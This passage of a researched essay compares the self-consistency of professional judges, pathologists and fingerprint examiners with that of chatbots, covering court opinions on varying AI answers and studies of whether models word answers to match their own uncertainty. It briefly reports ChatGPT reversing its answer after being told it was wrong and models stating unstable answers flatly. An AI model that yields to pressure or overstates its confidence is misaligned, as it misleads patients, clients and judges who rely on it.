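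Dhami posted booklets of 41 invented cases to courts around the country, and 81 magistrates completed them. Seven cases near the end duplicated earlier ones with only the defendant's name changed. Of the 81, 29 made the same decision both times on all seven. The magistrates' experience on the bench made no measurable difference to their consistency.

She scored each magistrate with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that chance alone would produce:

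κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of decisions that matched and *p*ₑ is the share that would match by chance. The average kappa was 0.69. The magistrates gave unconditional bail in about 45% of cases, conditional bail in another 45% and custody in 10%, so two random decisions with that mix would match about 41% of the time. A kappa of 0.69 corresponds to about 82% of decisions matching. In a later study in the same thesis, 25 of 132 magistrates were fully consistent and the average kappa was slightly above 0.6. Those magistrates rated their confidence at more than 8 out of 10 on average.

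These figures probably don't apply directly to real hearings. Nobody's liberty depended on the booklets, and the duplicates came at the end, when the magistrates may have been tired. The figures also count a switch between the two kinds of bail the same as a switch from bail to custody. But real hearings leave little time for reflection. The 20 decisions Dhami timed during a court session took a little over three minutes on average.

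There seems to be no published study of practising lawyers judging the same case twice. Ashton (2000) reviewed research on whether professionals repeat their own judgments and found it concentrated in medicine and psychology, meteorology, human resources and business. He called knowledge of the subject "quite meager". Anyone who claims that a model is less consistent than a lawyer, or at least as consistent, is therefore guessing how consistent lawyers are.

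| Professionals | What they judged twice | Second judgments that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Pathologists | PD-L1 in lung tumours, 1% and 50% cut-offs | 4% and 9% |
| Pathologists | Breast biopsies: invasive cancer, in situ cancer, atypia | 8%, 16% and 47% |
| Fingerprint examiners | Matching and non-matching pairs | 10% and 14% |
| Magistrates | Bail decisions | about 18% (estimated from kappa) |
| Radiologists | Lung scans, normal or abnormal | 17% to 32% |

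The models in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's legal study contradicted themselves at rates comparable to those of these professionals. Two answers from Claude 3.5 conflicted at most 5% of the time, and two from GPT-4o between 4% and 22%. But the models had to name a winner, while the fingerprint examiners could say "no conclusion." Most of the examiners' changes were to or from that answer, reflecting a loss or gain of confidence that a forced choice can't record.

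### Level, pattern and occasion noise

In their 2021 book *Noise*, psychologist Daniel Kahneman, management scholar Olivier Sibony and legal scholar Cass Sunstein use "noise" to mean unwanted variation in judgments that ought to agree. Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'* gives the example of judges who sentence people to a month, a year or seven years for the same crime.

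The book divides this variation by its source, and strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* gives an example of each type. Level noise is variation in people's average judgments, as when one judge sentences bank robbers more harshly than another. Pattern noise is variation in how people respond to particular cases, as when two underwriters price the same insurance policy differently. Occasion noise is variation within one person, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

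A simple model puts the parts together. Judge *j*'s verdict on case *c* on occasion *t*, expressed as a number such as months in prison, is

*J* = *m*(*c*) + *L*(*j*) + *P*(*j*, *c*) + *O*(*j*, *c*, *t*)

where *m* is the average for the case, *L* is the judge's general severity, *P* is that judge's lasting reaction to that sort of case and *O* is whatever differs that day. If the last three are independent, their variances add up to the total. Suppose that the standard deviations are 12 months for level, 9 for pattern and 4 for occasion. The total is √(144 + 81 + 16), or about 15.5 months. If every judge became perfectly repeatable, it would fall only to 15.

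Resampling a model measures occasion noise, the variation that remains when the model and the question stay the same. Making a model deterministic removes only this noise, so two people who consult different products can still get opposite answers. Occasion noise may also account for a different share of disagreement in models than in people. On non-matching fingerprints, examiners disagreed with their own earlier decisions about 70% as often as with another examiner's, so much of the apparent disagreement between experts was inconsistency within each of them. Claude 3.5 disagreed far more often with GPT-4o than with itself, but GPT-4o was less consistent with itself, so the contrast with examiners doesn't hold for every model.

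The resemblance to human occasion noise is also incomplete. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Sibony describes people judging the same problem differently under conditions that shouldn't matter, and he says that judges' sentences can vary with the temperature outside. A resampled model gets identical input each time. The closest equivalent for a model is a trivial change in the text. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) tested such changes on models that act as judges. The locally run models always chose the most likely token, so any change in their verdicts came from the text. At a realistic level of informal wording, about 12% of a Llama model's verdicts flipped, while no single kind of surface change flipped more than around 2% of a GPT model's. A model can therefore give the same answer to identical requests every time and still have the kind of noise Sibony describes.

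### Does human inconsistency excuse a model's?

A defender of chatbots could argue from these findings that a model's variation is harmless, since people vary too. Judge Kevin Newsom of a US federal appeals court has made a related comparison between models and human speakers.

The comparison does weaken the argument from variance, which treats an unexplained change of conclusion as a sign that the speaker held no judgment. Applied to people, the argument would mean that 52 of Dhami's 81 magistrates had no real view on at least one case, and that nine correct fingerprint identifications were insincere because the examiner later said the opposite. Hardly anyone would accept the second claim. The ideal of a considered opinion never described how experts behave when someone secretly tests them twice on the same case. Practice Direction 35 requires an English expert to state a true opinion and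 to give notice of a change, and experts can do both even if they would not always write the same report.

But this shows only that variation isn't proof of insincerity. Common variation can still do harm, as when a defendant waits in custody though the same magistrate would have granted bail to an identical one. The professions don't treat their own variation as harmless either. Dhami responded to her findings by calling for clearer law and stricter guidelines, according to The Independent's *JPs inconsistent on bail decisions erratic*. Hospitals sometimes have a second radiologist reread scans, and *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology* found that specialists rereading abdominal scans differed from the first reader in about 12% to 50% of cases, depending on the study. *Measuring clinical uncertainty and equipoise by applying the agreement study methodology* proposes asking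 many clinicians about the same patients and using their disagreement to measure how uncertain a choice of treatment is.

A better objection to the comparison is that a professional gives one answer, remembers it and has to live with it. The claim about memory is the weakest part of this objection. In *Assessing Complex Emergency Management with Clinical Case-Vignettes*, 30 obstetricians each received four descriptions of severe bleeding after childbirth, two of them taken from cases they had managed themselves. Only one obstetrician correctly identified both. Yet the treatment they chose on paper agreed substantially with the treatment in their patients' records. These doctors had a settled way of practising that didn't depend much on remembering the cases.

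The written record does more to hold a professional to one opinion. If a pathologist's second report contradicts the first, a colleague or a patient's lawyer can compare the two and ask why. A chatbot user who starts a new conversation has no such record unless someone keeps one. A hospital could store a model's first answer about a patient and require a reason for any departure from it, so the difference lies more in how institutions use models than in the models themselves. A record also does not make the original answer any less arbitrary. A biopsy report that says "atypia" is as final as one that says "invasive cancer", though a pathologist who reads the same slide again is much less likely to repeat the diagnosis of atypia.

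The comparison is harder to judge at scale. If 10,000 people put the 14-to-6 question to one model, about 3,000 of them will get the less common answer. If they asked 10,000 different lawyers instead, they would also get conflicting advice, and possibly more of it, because level and pattern noise would add to occasion noise. But one company supplies both of the model's answers, at the same time and under the same name, while no lawyer has necessarily contradicted himself.

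Relying on one source also weakens second opinions. Ulery and colleagues retested 226 wrong exclusions and found that examiners repeated 30% of their own errors, and estimated that a different examiner would have repeated only 19%. An independent colleague is therefore a better check than a second look by the same person. Asking the same chatbot again is like that second look, and it can be worthless when the model is consistently wrong, as Claude Opus 4.6 was on parts of the spacecraft statute.

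Professionals have a better excuse than AI companies for not knowing how often their answers change. Measuring the fingerprint examiners' inconsistency took a special test and a seven-month wait, and the researchers never told individual examiners how they had done on the first test. A pathologist has no practical way to find out how often she would reverse her own diagnosis. A company that offers a model for medical or legal questions can put each question to it 20 times in a few minutes and count how often the answer changes.

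## What courts and users have made of varying answers

In 2024 two American judges noticed that a chatbot changed its answer when asked again. One took the change as a reason to distrust the chatbot as a source of evidence. The other shared that worry at first but came to think that the variation made chatbots more useful. Neither case's outcome depended on this point.

### Three answers to one sum

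Michael Weber left a trust for his son Owen that included a vacation property on Cat Island in the Bahamas. The trustee, Michael's sister Susan, didn't sell it until 2022. Owen argued that she should have sold it years earlier and invested the money. His expert witness, Charles Ranson, estimated what the money would have earned and used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to check his calculations. On the witness stand, Ranson couldn't recall what he had typed, name the sources Copilot had relied on or explain how it worked.

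In *In re Weber*, Judge Schopf (2024) used a court computer to ask Copilot what $250,000 invested in the Vanguard Balanced Index Fund on 31 December 2004 would have been worth on 31 January 2021. Copilot answered $949,070.97. On two other court computers, the same question produced $948,209.63 and slightly more than $951,000. The highest and lowest figures differ by about $2,800, or 0.3%. Schopf acknowledged that the differences weren't large, but wrote that "the fact there are variations at all" called into question Copilot's reliability as a source of evidence.

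That remark is part of Schopf's reasoning, not his holding. He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that it should go through a Frye hearing, where a New York court asks whether a method is generally accepted in its field. Ranson insisted that his field accepted the use of AI tools but couldn't name a publication to support this. Schopf contrasted this with an earlier New York case about DNA software, in which experts had explained the mathematics and pointed to peer-reviewed articles.

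Schopf had already found that Owen hadn't proved a breach of duty, and he had rejected Ranson's figures for other reasons, so Copilot didn't decide the case. Ranson had started his calculation from a date more than three years before the trust owned the property. He had also skipped the analysis that he himself called the industry standard, because it cost too much.

Comparing answers from three computers is also a rough test, and Schopf would have learned more from a calculation based on the fund's published returns. He then asked Copilot whether it was reliable. It answered "You bet" and recommended checking critical matters with experts, which he took as a sign that its developers knew it needed human supervision. The decision records one reply, and asking again might have produced a different one.

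### Thirty definitions of one phrase

Five weeks earlier, a federal appeals court had ruled on the sentence of Joseph Deleon, who robbed a convenience store by pointing a gun at the cashier. The record did not show that he touched the cashier, and he left after about a minute. The federal sentencing guidelines call for a higher sentence range if a robber "physically restrained" anyone. Rosenbaum (2024), writing for the court in *United States v. Deleon*, upheld the increase because the court's earlier decisions required it, though all three judges thought the court had misread the phrase in those decisions.

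Judge Newsom wrote separately about how to find the ordinary meaning of a phrase that no reputable dictionary seems to define. He asked ChatGPT, then Claude, and both described restraint by physical force or devices. When he repeated the question to Claude, the wording of the answer changed a little, which he said "rocked me back on my heels". He worried that the model might not accurately predict how people use the phrase, and pointed out that the definitions in a printed dictionary don't change within seconds.

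So he put the question to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash ten times each, using a new chat every time. The answers varied in length and in the examples they gave, but he found a "common core" in all 30, that physical restraint requires tangible force applied through bodily contact or some device. He thought this agreement justified more confidence that the models had the meaning right. One of his law clerks also ran the question at temperature 0 and got much the same definition.

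Newsom gave two reasons for no longer worrying about varying answers. Chatbot makers build in some variety because most people use chatbots for tasks such as brainstorming, where repetition is unhelpful. And if someone asked every speaker of American English what "physically restrained" means, the replies would differ in detail but share a core, which in his view is the ordinary meaning. He thought slight variation in a model's answers resembled this variation among speakers, and called it "a virtue rather than a vice". He recommended models only as an aid alongside dictionaries and other traditional tools.

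Newsom's experiment couldn't have shown whether a model's verdict would change, because he asked what "physically restrained" means, not whether Deleon had physically restrained the cashier. He acknowledged that other researchers ask models to decide the case itself. Still, four of Claude's ten answers, printed in the appendix to his opinion in *Deleon*, list blocking someone's path as an example of physical restraint, and the other six don't. A robber who had only stood in a doorway could get a different result depending on which answer the judge read.

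### Sums, usage and advice

The judges reacted differently partly because they had asked different kinds of questions. An investment has one correct value once the assumptions are set, such as whether fees come out of the fund. If Copilot used the same assumptions each time, at least two of Schopf's three figures were wrong. Ordinary meaning depends on how millions of people use words, and their usage varies, so an accurate source can word its answers differently.

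Neither judge's test would work in the other's case. Schopf's objection to any variation would rule out Newsom's definitions, which rarely matched word for word. Looking for a common core, as Newsom did, would mean accepting all three of Copilot's figures as "about $950,000". That might be a useful estimate, but the figures' agreement couldn't show that it was correct.

Legal and medical advice differs from both arithmetic and a report on how people talk. Newsom's tolerance makes sense for differences in wording, but not for a model that favours the State in 14 answers and the advertisers in six, because those answers have no common core on the one point the client asked about. Schopf's standard is too strict for advice, since doctors don't explain a diagnosis in the same words every time.

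### Opinion or data

Newsom's critics object to the comparison with a survey. They make their case in *LLM AIs as Tools for Empirical Textualism*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mainly by law professors. The critics favour corpus linguistics, which studies how people use a word by searching large collections of text. They revisited a question from Newsom's earlier opinion in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024) about whether installing an in-ground trampoline is "landscaping" under an insurance policy.

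The critics asked ChatGPT this question 100 times. It answered yes 68 times, no 18 times, and that it could be, under certain conditions, 14 times. At those rates, two people who each asked once would get a yes and a no about 24% of the time. In a separate test, ChatGPT said yes, then changed its answer to no after the critics told it that it was wrong and asked again.

The critics conclude that such answers are opinion, not data. Anyone can repeat a corpus search and get the same result, so it can check a judge's own preferences. A chatbot can't provide that check if its answer changes by chance or under pressure. It is also a single model with a single set of training data, and the critics call its answers "the opinion of the one" and see no basis for treating them as a survey of many people.

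The critics are right about a single answer, but the 68–14–18 split is a measurement that someone else could repeat. It measures the model, and it might not measure how English speakers use the word "landscaping," because a higher temperature would change the split without any change in usage. Newsom couldn't find out what temperature the consumer chatbots used.

Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, asked two models the trampoline question ten times each in March 2025. The table shows their results beside the critics' 100 answers.

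| Model | Answers | Yes | Could be | No, or generally not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (the critics' test) | 100 | 68 | 14 | 18 |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

None of GPT-4's ten answers was a no, which is consistent with the critics' figures, because a model that answers no 18% of the time will still give ten answers without a no about 14% of the time. The contrast with Gemini is more serious, since every Gemini answer leaned towards no. A judge who asked either product the question ten times would have found a common core in its answers, but GPT-4's core conflicts with Gemini's.

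Product updates cause problems too. In *Snell*, Newsom also consulted Google's Bard, which gave an equivocal answer, but Google replaced Bard with Gemini three months before the court issued its decision. Nielsen and colleagues point out that his chatbot evidence was out of date when it appeared.

### Models as readers of legal texts

Later work compares models with courts and with ordinary people. Scher (2025), in *Beyond Words*, chose eight decisions of the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, that turned on whether a legal text was ambiguous. For each case, GPT-4 Turbo received 100 rewordings of the question and had to reply with a number from 0 (a confident no) to 100 (a confident yes). Scher did not simply use the number the model printed. He took its five most probable numbers *x*ᵢ, with their probabilities *p*ᵢ, and calculated

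confidence = Σ *p*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

If the model put 60% on 100 and 40% on 50, for example, the average score would be 80. Scher took an average near 0 or 100 to mean that the text was clear, and one further from either end to mean that it was ambiguous.

The model disagreed with the court's majority in half of the eight cases, according to the abstract and the case-by-case list, though a sentence in the article counts five matches. That is too few cases to show how well the model would do in general, but the individual results show that a match can be misleading. In a case about whether the time Amazon workers spent in security queues counted as work, the court found the law ambiguous, and the model's average score of 66 seems to agree. But its scores clustered around 0, 50 and 100, so small changes in wording moved it between opposite confident answers.

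In an estate-tax case, the majority and the model both treated the text as clear but disagreed about its meaning. The majority held that the phrase "on the date of the decedent's death" limited only one of two verbs, while the model's answers overwhelmingly applied it to both.

Scher also summarises a larger study by Jonathan Choi, which tests Newsom's analogy more directly. Choi asked eight models and 1,007 people the same questions about ordinary meaning. The agreement score was 0.051 among the models and 0.285 among the people. The people were far from unanimous, but they shared intuitions that the models apparently didn't. Choi compared different models, so the study doesn't show whether repeated answers from one model vary as people's answers do.

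Counting a model's answers can measure its uncertainty, although Choi and Scher think it is the wrong method because the temperature setting determines how much the answers vary. At temperature 1, answers appear in proportion to the model's own probabilities, so counting enough of them estimates the probabilities that Scher reads off directly. Counting misleads at other settings, or when the setting is unknown. Reading the probabilities directly also works better for a bare number, like the one Scher requested, than for a conclusion that follows a page of analysis.

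Legal writers remain divided. Sandgrund (2026), in *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts*, notes that James Grimmelmann and colleagues consider models unfit for judges' chambers because their answers are inconsistent and may not measure meaning at all. Sandgrund, a Colorado lawyer, is more sympathetic to Newsom, despite the poor early results of his own informal test. He repeatedly asked chatbots about Wilderness Frisbee, a little-known game on which he believes there is only one published source. For nearly three years no two answers matched, and they contained more and more invented details. In June 2026, the three leading models gave accurate and consistent answers. A single obscure topic proves little, but the results suggest that variation caused by missing information can disappear as products improve, though variation on a question that divides judges may remain.

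### The stalled federal rule

Schopf's disclosure duty comes from one New York court. The body that drafts evidence rules for the federal courts has proposed a broader rule, Federal Rule of Evidence 707. According to the National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026), it would apply when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert witness, if the same conclusion from a witness would count as expert testimony. The evidence would have to meet Rule 702's conditions for experts, which means it must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, use reliable methods, and apply those methods reliably to the case.

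The drafters' example was an AI diagnostic report, offered in a malpractice suit, that concludes a doctor missed a diagnosis. The four conditions don't mention repeatability, but a judge deciding whether a method was reliable could ask what happened when someone ran the report again. The rule would not have covered Ranson's use of Copilot even in a federal court, because he was an expert witness and Rule 702 would have applied to him directly.

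The proposal has stalled. The National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the advisory committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it, with the Justice Department dissenting. Trial lawyers objected that it could impose expert standards on routine evidence such as location data. Others warned that poorer litigants couldn't afford the technical experts it would require. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the Justice Department predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation" in a 13-page letter.

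*Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (Overley, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the advisory committee put off action while it studied a survey of nearly 1,000 judges and planned a symposium. In June the committee above it sent the rule back for revision and further study. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. According to the National Law Review, without the rule, a party offering an AI-generated damages estimate usually has to show only that the estimate is relevant and authentic.

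### What people expect from a single answer

The two judges' opinions also show how they reacted as users when a chatbot's answers varied. Newsom's trust fell, then recovered once he had an explanation and 30 answers that agreed in substance. Schopf had no expert to explain the three figures and remained distrustful. Two judges examining possible legal tools don't represent patients or clients, but their reactions suggest that trust depends on what kind of answer people think a question has and on whether anyone explains the variation.

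Nielsen and colleagues argue that the chat window hides this variation because it shows one finished answer from one model, with no sign that another attempt might have ended differently. Even an arbitrary first answer can influence what someone decides, and they cite a laboratory experiment in which an arbitrary number affected sentences at least as much as legal precedent did. They also cite a study of judges in Shenzhen who reached a decision and then asked a model to write the justification. A judge who works that way won't find out whether the model would have justified the opposite decision as fluently.

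Nielsen and colleagues suspect that judges will consult models mostly on hard cases, as Newsom did in *Snell* when he turned to ChatGPT after puzzling over the trampoline for "hours and hours (and hours)". If so, judges will ask for help on the kind of question where some models often reverse themselves, as the appeals with dissents showed.

They propose a different interface. ChainForge, a free research tool, sends a question to several models as many times as the user chooses and saves every answer with the prompt that produced it. Ten answers from each of three models are a lot to read, so another tool highlights similarly worded sentences that appear in similar places. The highlighting makes Newsom's common core easier to check. But "this is landscaping" and "this is not landscaping" are similar sentences too, so a hurried reader could mistake opposite answers for agreement. Nielsen and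 colleagues, who work on such tools, call for more experiments on how interfaces affect legal users.

Seeing several answers could also lead people to trust them too much. Newsom treated agreement among answers as a sign that they were correct. Nielsen and colleagues call this a tempting mistake and cite a 2024 workshop study by Swoopes and others as evidence that other users make it too. A patient could mistake ten matching recommendations for agreement among doctors. Brandon Waldon and colleagues propose asking the chatbot for the strongest arguments on both sides. This would at least show the patient that there is another side, but Nielsen and colleagues object that replies through a chat window would still carry the same risks of instability and undue influence.

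None of this work measures what a patient or client infers from one unqualified answer. A direct test would show people a chatbot's verdict, ask them how likely it is to give the same verdict again, and compare their guesses with how often it does. A second test could randomly assign people to see a single answer, several matching answers, several answers with one that differs, or a single answer with a note that 14 out of 20 answers agreed.

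The second test would need to record what people did next, such as paying for an appeal or seeking a second opinion, because people may say they trust a chatbot less and still follow its advice. It would also need to include both stable and unstable questions, because a display that made people equally wary of a 20–0 answer and a 14–6 answer would lower their trust without helping them decide which advice to check.

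## Experiments on whether models can report their own spread

An adviser whose answer could easily have come out differently can tell the client so, as a tax lawyer does by writing "more likely than not" when a "will" opinion isn't possible. A model could do the same if its wording reflected how often it reaches each conclusion. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether models do this, mostly with disappointing results.

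### Scoring one answer

*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) proposed the method that most later work uses. For every claim in an answer, the method compares two numbers between 0 and 1.

The first is the model's intrinsic confidence in the claim. The researchers ask the same question 20 more times and count the new answers that contradict the claim:

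confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers / 20)

If the model first replied that Barack Obama was born in 1961, then "August 4, 1961" agrees with that reply and "1962" contradicts it.

The second number, decisiveness, is the probability that a reader would give the claim, judging only by how the answer is worded. "He was born in 1961" scores close to 1, and "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure" scores lower. The two numbers combine into a faithfulness score:

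faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

An answer with several claims gets the average of their scores.

Suppose a model answers the Colorado question with a flat "The State should prevail", and 14 of 20 further answers agree. Its confidence is 1 − 6/20 = 0.7. A flat verdict has a decisiveness of about 1, so its faithfulness is 1 − |1 − 0.7| = 0.7. If the model had written "the State probably has the better case", whose decisiveness a reader might put at 0.7, the score would be 1. A client who instead got a flat verdict for the advertisers would have an answer with a confidence of only about 0.3, and its faithfulness would also be about 0.3. Needless doubt also lowers the score. If all 20 further answers agreed with the first but the model wrote "it could go either way", the answer would score about 0.5.

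A second model does the counting and rates the wording. On 100 examples, its confidence scores correlated at 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own labels. Its ratings of wording were less reliable. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) compared ratings made with the 2024 instructions to a survey of how people interpret hedging phrases and found a correlation of only 0.21. Their own instructions reached 0.67. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reached 0.88 on short answers, so the newer results use more reliable measurements of wording than the 2024 ones.

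### What a score of 0.5 means

Averaging faithfulness over many questions would favour models with more knowledge. A model that never hedges has a decisiveness of 1 on every question, so its average faithfulness equals its average confidence. If its average confidence were 0.8, it would score 0.8.

Yona and colleagues therefore report a different average, conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). They sort the answers into ten bands by confidence, average the faithfulness within each band, and give every band equal weight. The invented example below, shortened to five bands, compares a model that states every answer flatly, a model that always writes "it could go either way", and a model whose wording roughly follows its confidence.

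| Confidence in the answer | Always flat (1.0) | Always "either way" (0.5) | Wording follows confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 (worded at 0.3) |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 (worded at 0.5) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 (worded at 0.6) |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 (worded at 0.8) |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.0 (worded at 0.9) |
| **cMFG** | **0.50** | **0.76** | **0.88** |

The researchers use 0.5 as the baseline because a model that always answers flatly gets that score. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) likewise gives 0.5 as the score when wording is completely unrelated to confidence. But the middle column shows that a hedge that never changes scores 0.76, and 0.75 with ten bands, even though it doesn't help the reader see which answers to doubt. A score of 0.7 could therefore come from doubt in the right places or from the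 same doubt everywhere. To distinguish the two, researchers need to check whether decisiveness and confidence rise and fall together.

The 2024 study ran that check on five models from Google and OpenAI, using questions about obscure facts and questions that people had typed into a search engine. Without special instructions, the models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 and never hedged, even on answers they often contradicted. When told to hedge if uncertain, Gemini Ultra reached 0.70 on the obscure facts but only 0.59 on the search questions. GPT-4's best result was 0.63. Even for two of the best combinations of model and instruction, decisiveness and confidence were only weakly correlated. The models still hedged on some answers they repeated reliably and stated some unreliable ones flatly.

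Weighting the bands equally also makes the average unreliable when a model nearly always repeats itself, because some bands then contain few answers or none. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* uses a variant that covers only the range of confidence a model shows and puts the same number of answers in each band.

### What better instructions achieve

Liu and colleagues ran the test much more widely, on 16 models and ten sets of questions covering general knowledge, science, mathematics and common sense. Without instructions about uncertainty, the models' average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best of four simple requests to express uncertainty, it rose to between 0.50 and 0.62. The best request differed between models.

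MetaFaith, the researchers' own method, changes only the answering model's instructions. A strong model writes a standing instruction that the answering model reads before every question. The most effective version describes the answering model as highly sensitive to its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedging phrases. Such instructions raised average cMFG by up to 0.30 compared with giving no instruction about uncertainty, and largely preserved accuracy. They also work on commercial models whose inner workings outsiders can't access.

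Liu and colleagues removed the description of self-awareness and kept the hedging examples to find out what the description contributed. The table shows the results on obscure facts with instructions written by GPT-4o.

| Model | Simple request to hedge | Hedging examples only | Full MetaFaith instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
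| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Between about half and four-fifths of each gain came from the hedging examples alone. None of the cMFG scores exceeds the 0.75 that a model would earn by always hedging the same way, so they can't show whether the models learned to hedge where they should or just to hedge more. Before MetaFaith, the same researchers had measured the correlation between models' average decisiveness and average confidence across the question sets. For 14 of the 16 models, it lay between −0.22 and 0.23.

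Human judges preferred MetaFaith's answers to those from the simple request in 83% of comparisons, and they agreed closely with one another. This is good evidence that people find the answers more useful, but it doesn't show whether the hedges fall on the answers that would change if the model were asked again.

Liu and colleagues also tested three calibration methods on four models. These methods aim to match confidence to accuracy, so that, for example, answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Two of them lowered cMFG from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29. A hospital that buys a well-calibrated system therefore can't assume that the system's wording will show which answers are unstable.

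### Why silence is an expensive alternative

A model could decline to answer whenever it is unsure, instead of hedging. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that this would suppress too many correct answers. Their argument depends on distinguishing calibration from discrimination, which is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone find the wrong 40%.

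Researchers measure discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Perfect sorting gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. In the studies that Yona, Geva and Matias review, AUROC mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions. On medical questions, Savage and colleagues found that GPT-4 reached 0.79 at best.

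Yona, Geva and Matias then simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71. If it answered every one of 1,000 questions, it would get 750 right and 250 wrong. To cut the wrong answers to 50, or 5% of all the questions, it would have to decline to answer whenever its confidence fell below a certain level. That would remove 200 wrong answers, but also about 390 right ones, or 52% of the right answers. About 410 answers would remain, and roughly one in eight of them would still be wrong.

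The 52% comes from invented data that the researchers shaped to match a published pattern, so it illustrates the loss but doesn't measure any product. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss would still be about 28%. It would fall below 5% only at 0.95 or more, which the researchers say is far above what any reported method achieves on questions that depend on knowledge. Better ways of reading a model's internal states might find a clearer signal of truth. Yona, Geva and Matias accept that such research is worthwhile, but they doubt that any signal covers the whole range of rare facts. Letting a model search the web doesn't remove the problem, since the model still has to judge when to search and how far to trust what it finds.

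### Saying "I am confident" and meaning repeatable

The three researchers propose an alternative called faithful uncertainty, in which the model keeps answering but words each answer according to its confidence. They define "I am confident" to mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" to mean that it might well give a conflicting one. They compare this to trust in a doctor, which depends less on the doctor knowing everything than on the doctor distinguishing a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis.

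For the 14-to-6 question, this definition gives the 70% found across repeated conversations, not the 98% or 2% that the model reaches within one. It also makes the goal easier to reach than accuracy, because a model can't always check its answers against the world, but its tendency to repeat an answer depends only on the model.

The weakness is that readers, such as patients, will take "I am confident" to mean that the answer is probably right. The scoring method has the same mismatch, because it measures decisiveness by how likely a reader would think the answer is to be true, but confidence by how much repeated answers agree. When a model is consistently wrong, as Claude Opus 4.6 was on parts of the spacecraft statute, its answers agree with each other, so "I am confident" is perfectly faithful even though the answer is false. Yona, Geva and Matias call such errors "honest mistakes" that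 only more knowledge can fix. Whether a professional could accept that as an excuse is a separate question.

They also describe practical obstacles:

- Training examples are fixed, while a model's knowledge changes during training. An example that teaches it to write "I'm not sure" about a fact it has since learned teaches false doubt.
- The usual later training, which makes models helpful and obedient, tends to make them more overconfident.
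- A model could pick up the style of doubt without the substance, for instance by hedging whenever a question contains a rare name.
- One number doesn't tell the user why the model is unsure.

Companies may also resist because users like decisive answers. The researchers reply that a model can mark one date or one line of code as uncertain without hedging the rest of the answer.

According to Yona, Geva and Matias, current leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on cMFG. They don't list the models behind that range, and it nearly matches the range from the 2024 study, so it may not describe the newest systems. They cite two 2025 studies, by Podolak and Verma and by Yoon and colleagues, as evidence that models trained to reason at length express their confidence better.

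### Summarising a whole set of answers

A client who gets a hedged answer learns that it is uncertain, but not what the other answers would have been. In *SelfReflect* (2026, first version 2025), Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, most of them at Apple, aim for a model to produce one text that describes everything it might answer, with the right weight on each possibility.

Kirchhof and colleagues illustrate how to summarize a model's answers with the question "What is the main city of France?" Repeated answers mostly name Paris, but a few name Toulouse or Marseille. A good summary puts Paris at about 75% and names the other two cities. "The capital of France is Paris" leaves out the minority answers. Adding that Orléans was once the capital would also make the summary wrong, because none of the sampled answers mentions Orléans. The researchers use "believes" to mean only the answers a model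 could give if someone sampled it repeatedly.

To make "good summary" precise, they ask what a reader could predict from it. Suppose one reader has seen 50 sampled answers and another has seen only the summary, and both try to predict the next answer. The summary is ideal if the second reader is at no disadvantage:

P(next answer | 50 answers) = P(next answer | summary)

Nobody can compute those probabilities for whole texts, so the test works one word at a time. Kirchhof and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the two sides match exactly when the predictions match for every missing word. The test has four steps:

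1. The researchers sample a new answer and blank out one word, as in "The first Australian Prime Minister Edmund _ was elected in 1901."
2. A second model, the judge, reads the summary and predicts the missing word.
3. The judge reads the 50 sampled answers and predicts the word again.
4. The researchers measure how much probability would have to move to turn one prediction into the other.

In the paper's example, the judge gives "Barton" 70% and "Deakin" 28% after reading the summary, but 78% and 18% after reading the answers. The summary therefore overstates Deakin's share by about ten points. Barton is the correct answer, and there was no Edmund Deakin; Alfred Deakin was the second prime minister. A faithful summary must still mention the wrong name, because it describes the model's answers, not Australian history.

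The full score averages this distance over the words of 50 new answers to each of 1,000 questions. To check the score, the researchers had another model write both sound and deliberately flawed summaries. The score detected even slight flaws and agreed with people's judgments of which summaries were faithful. It also did better than asking a model to rate each summary.

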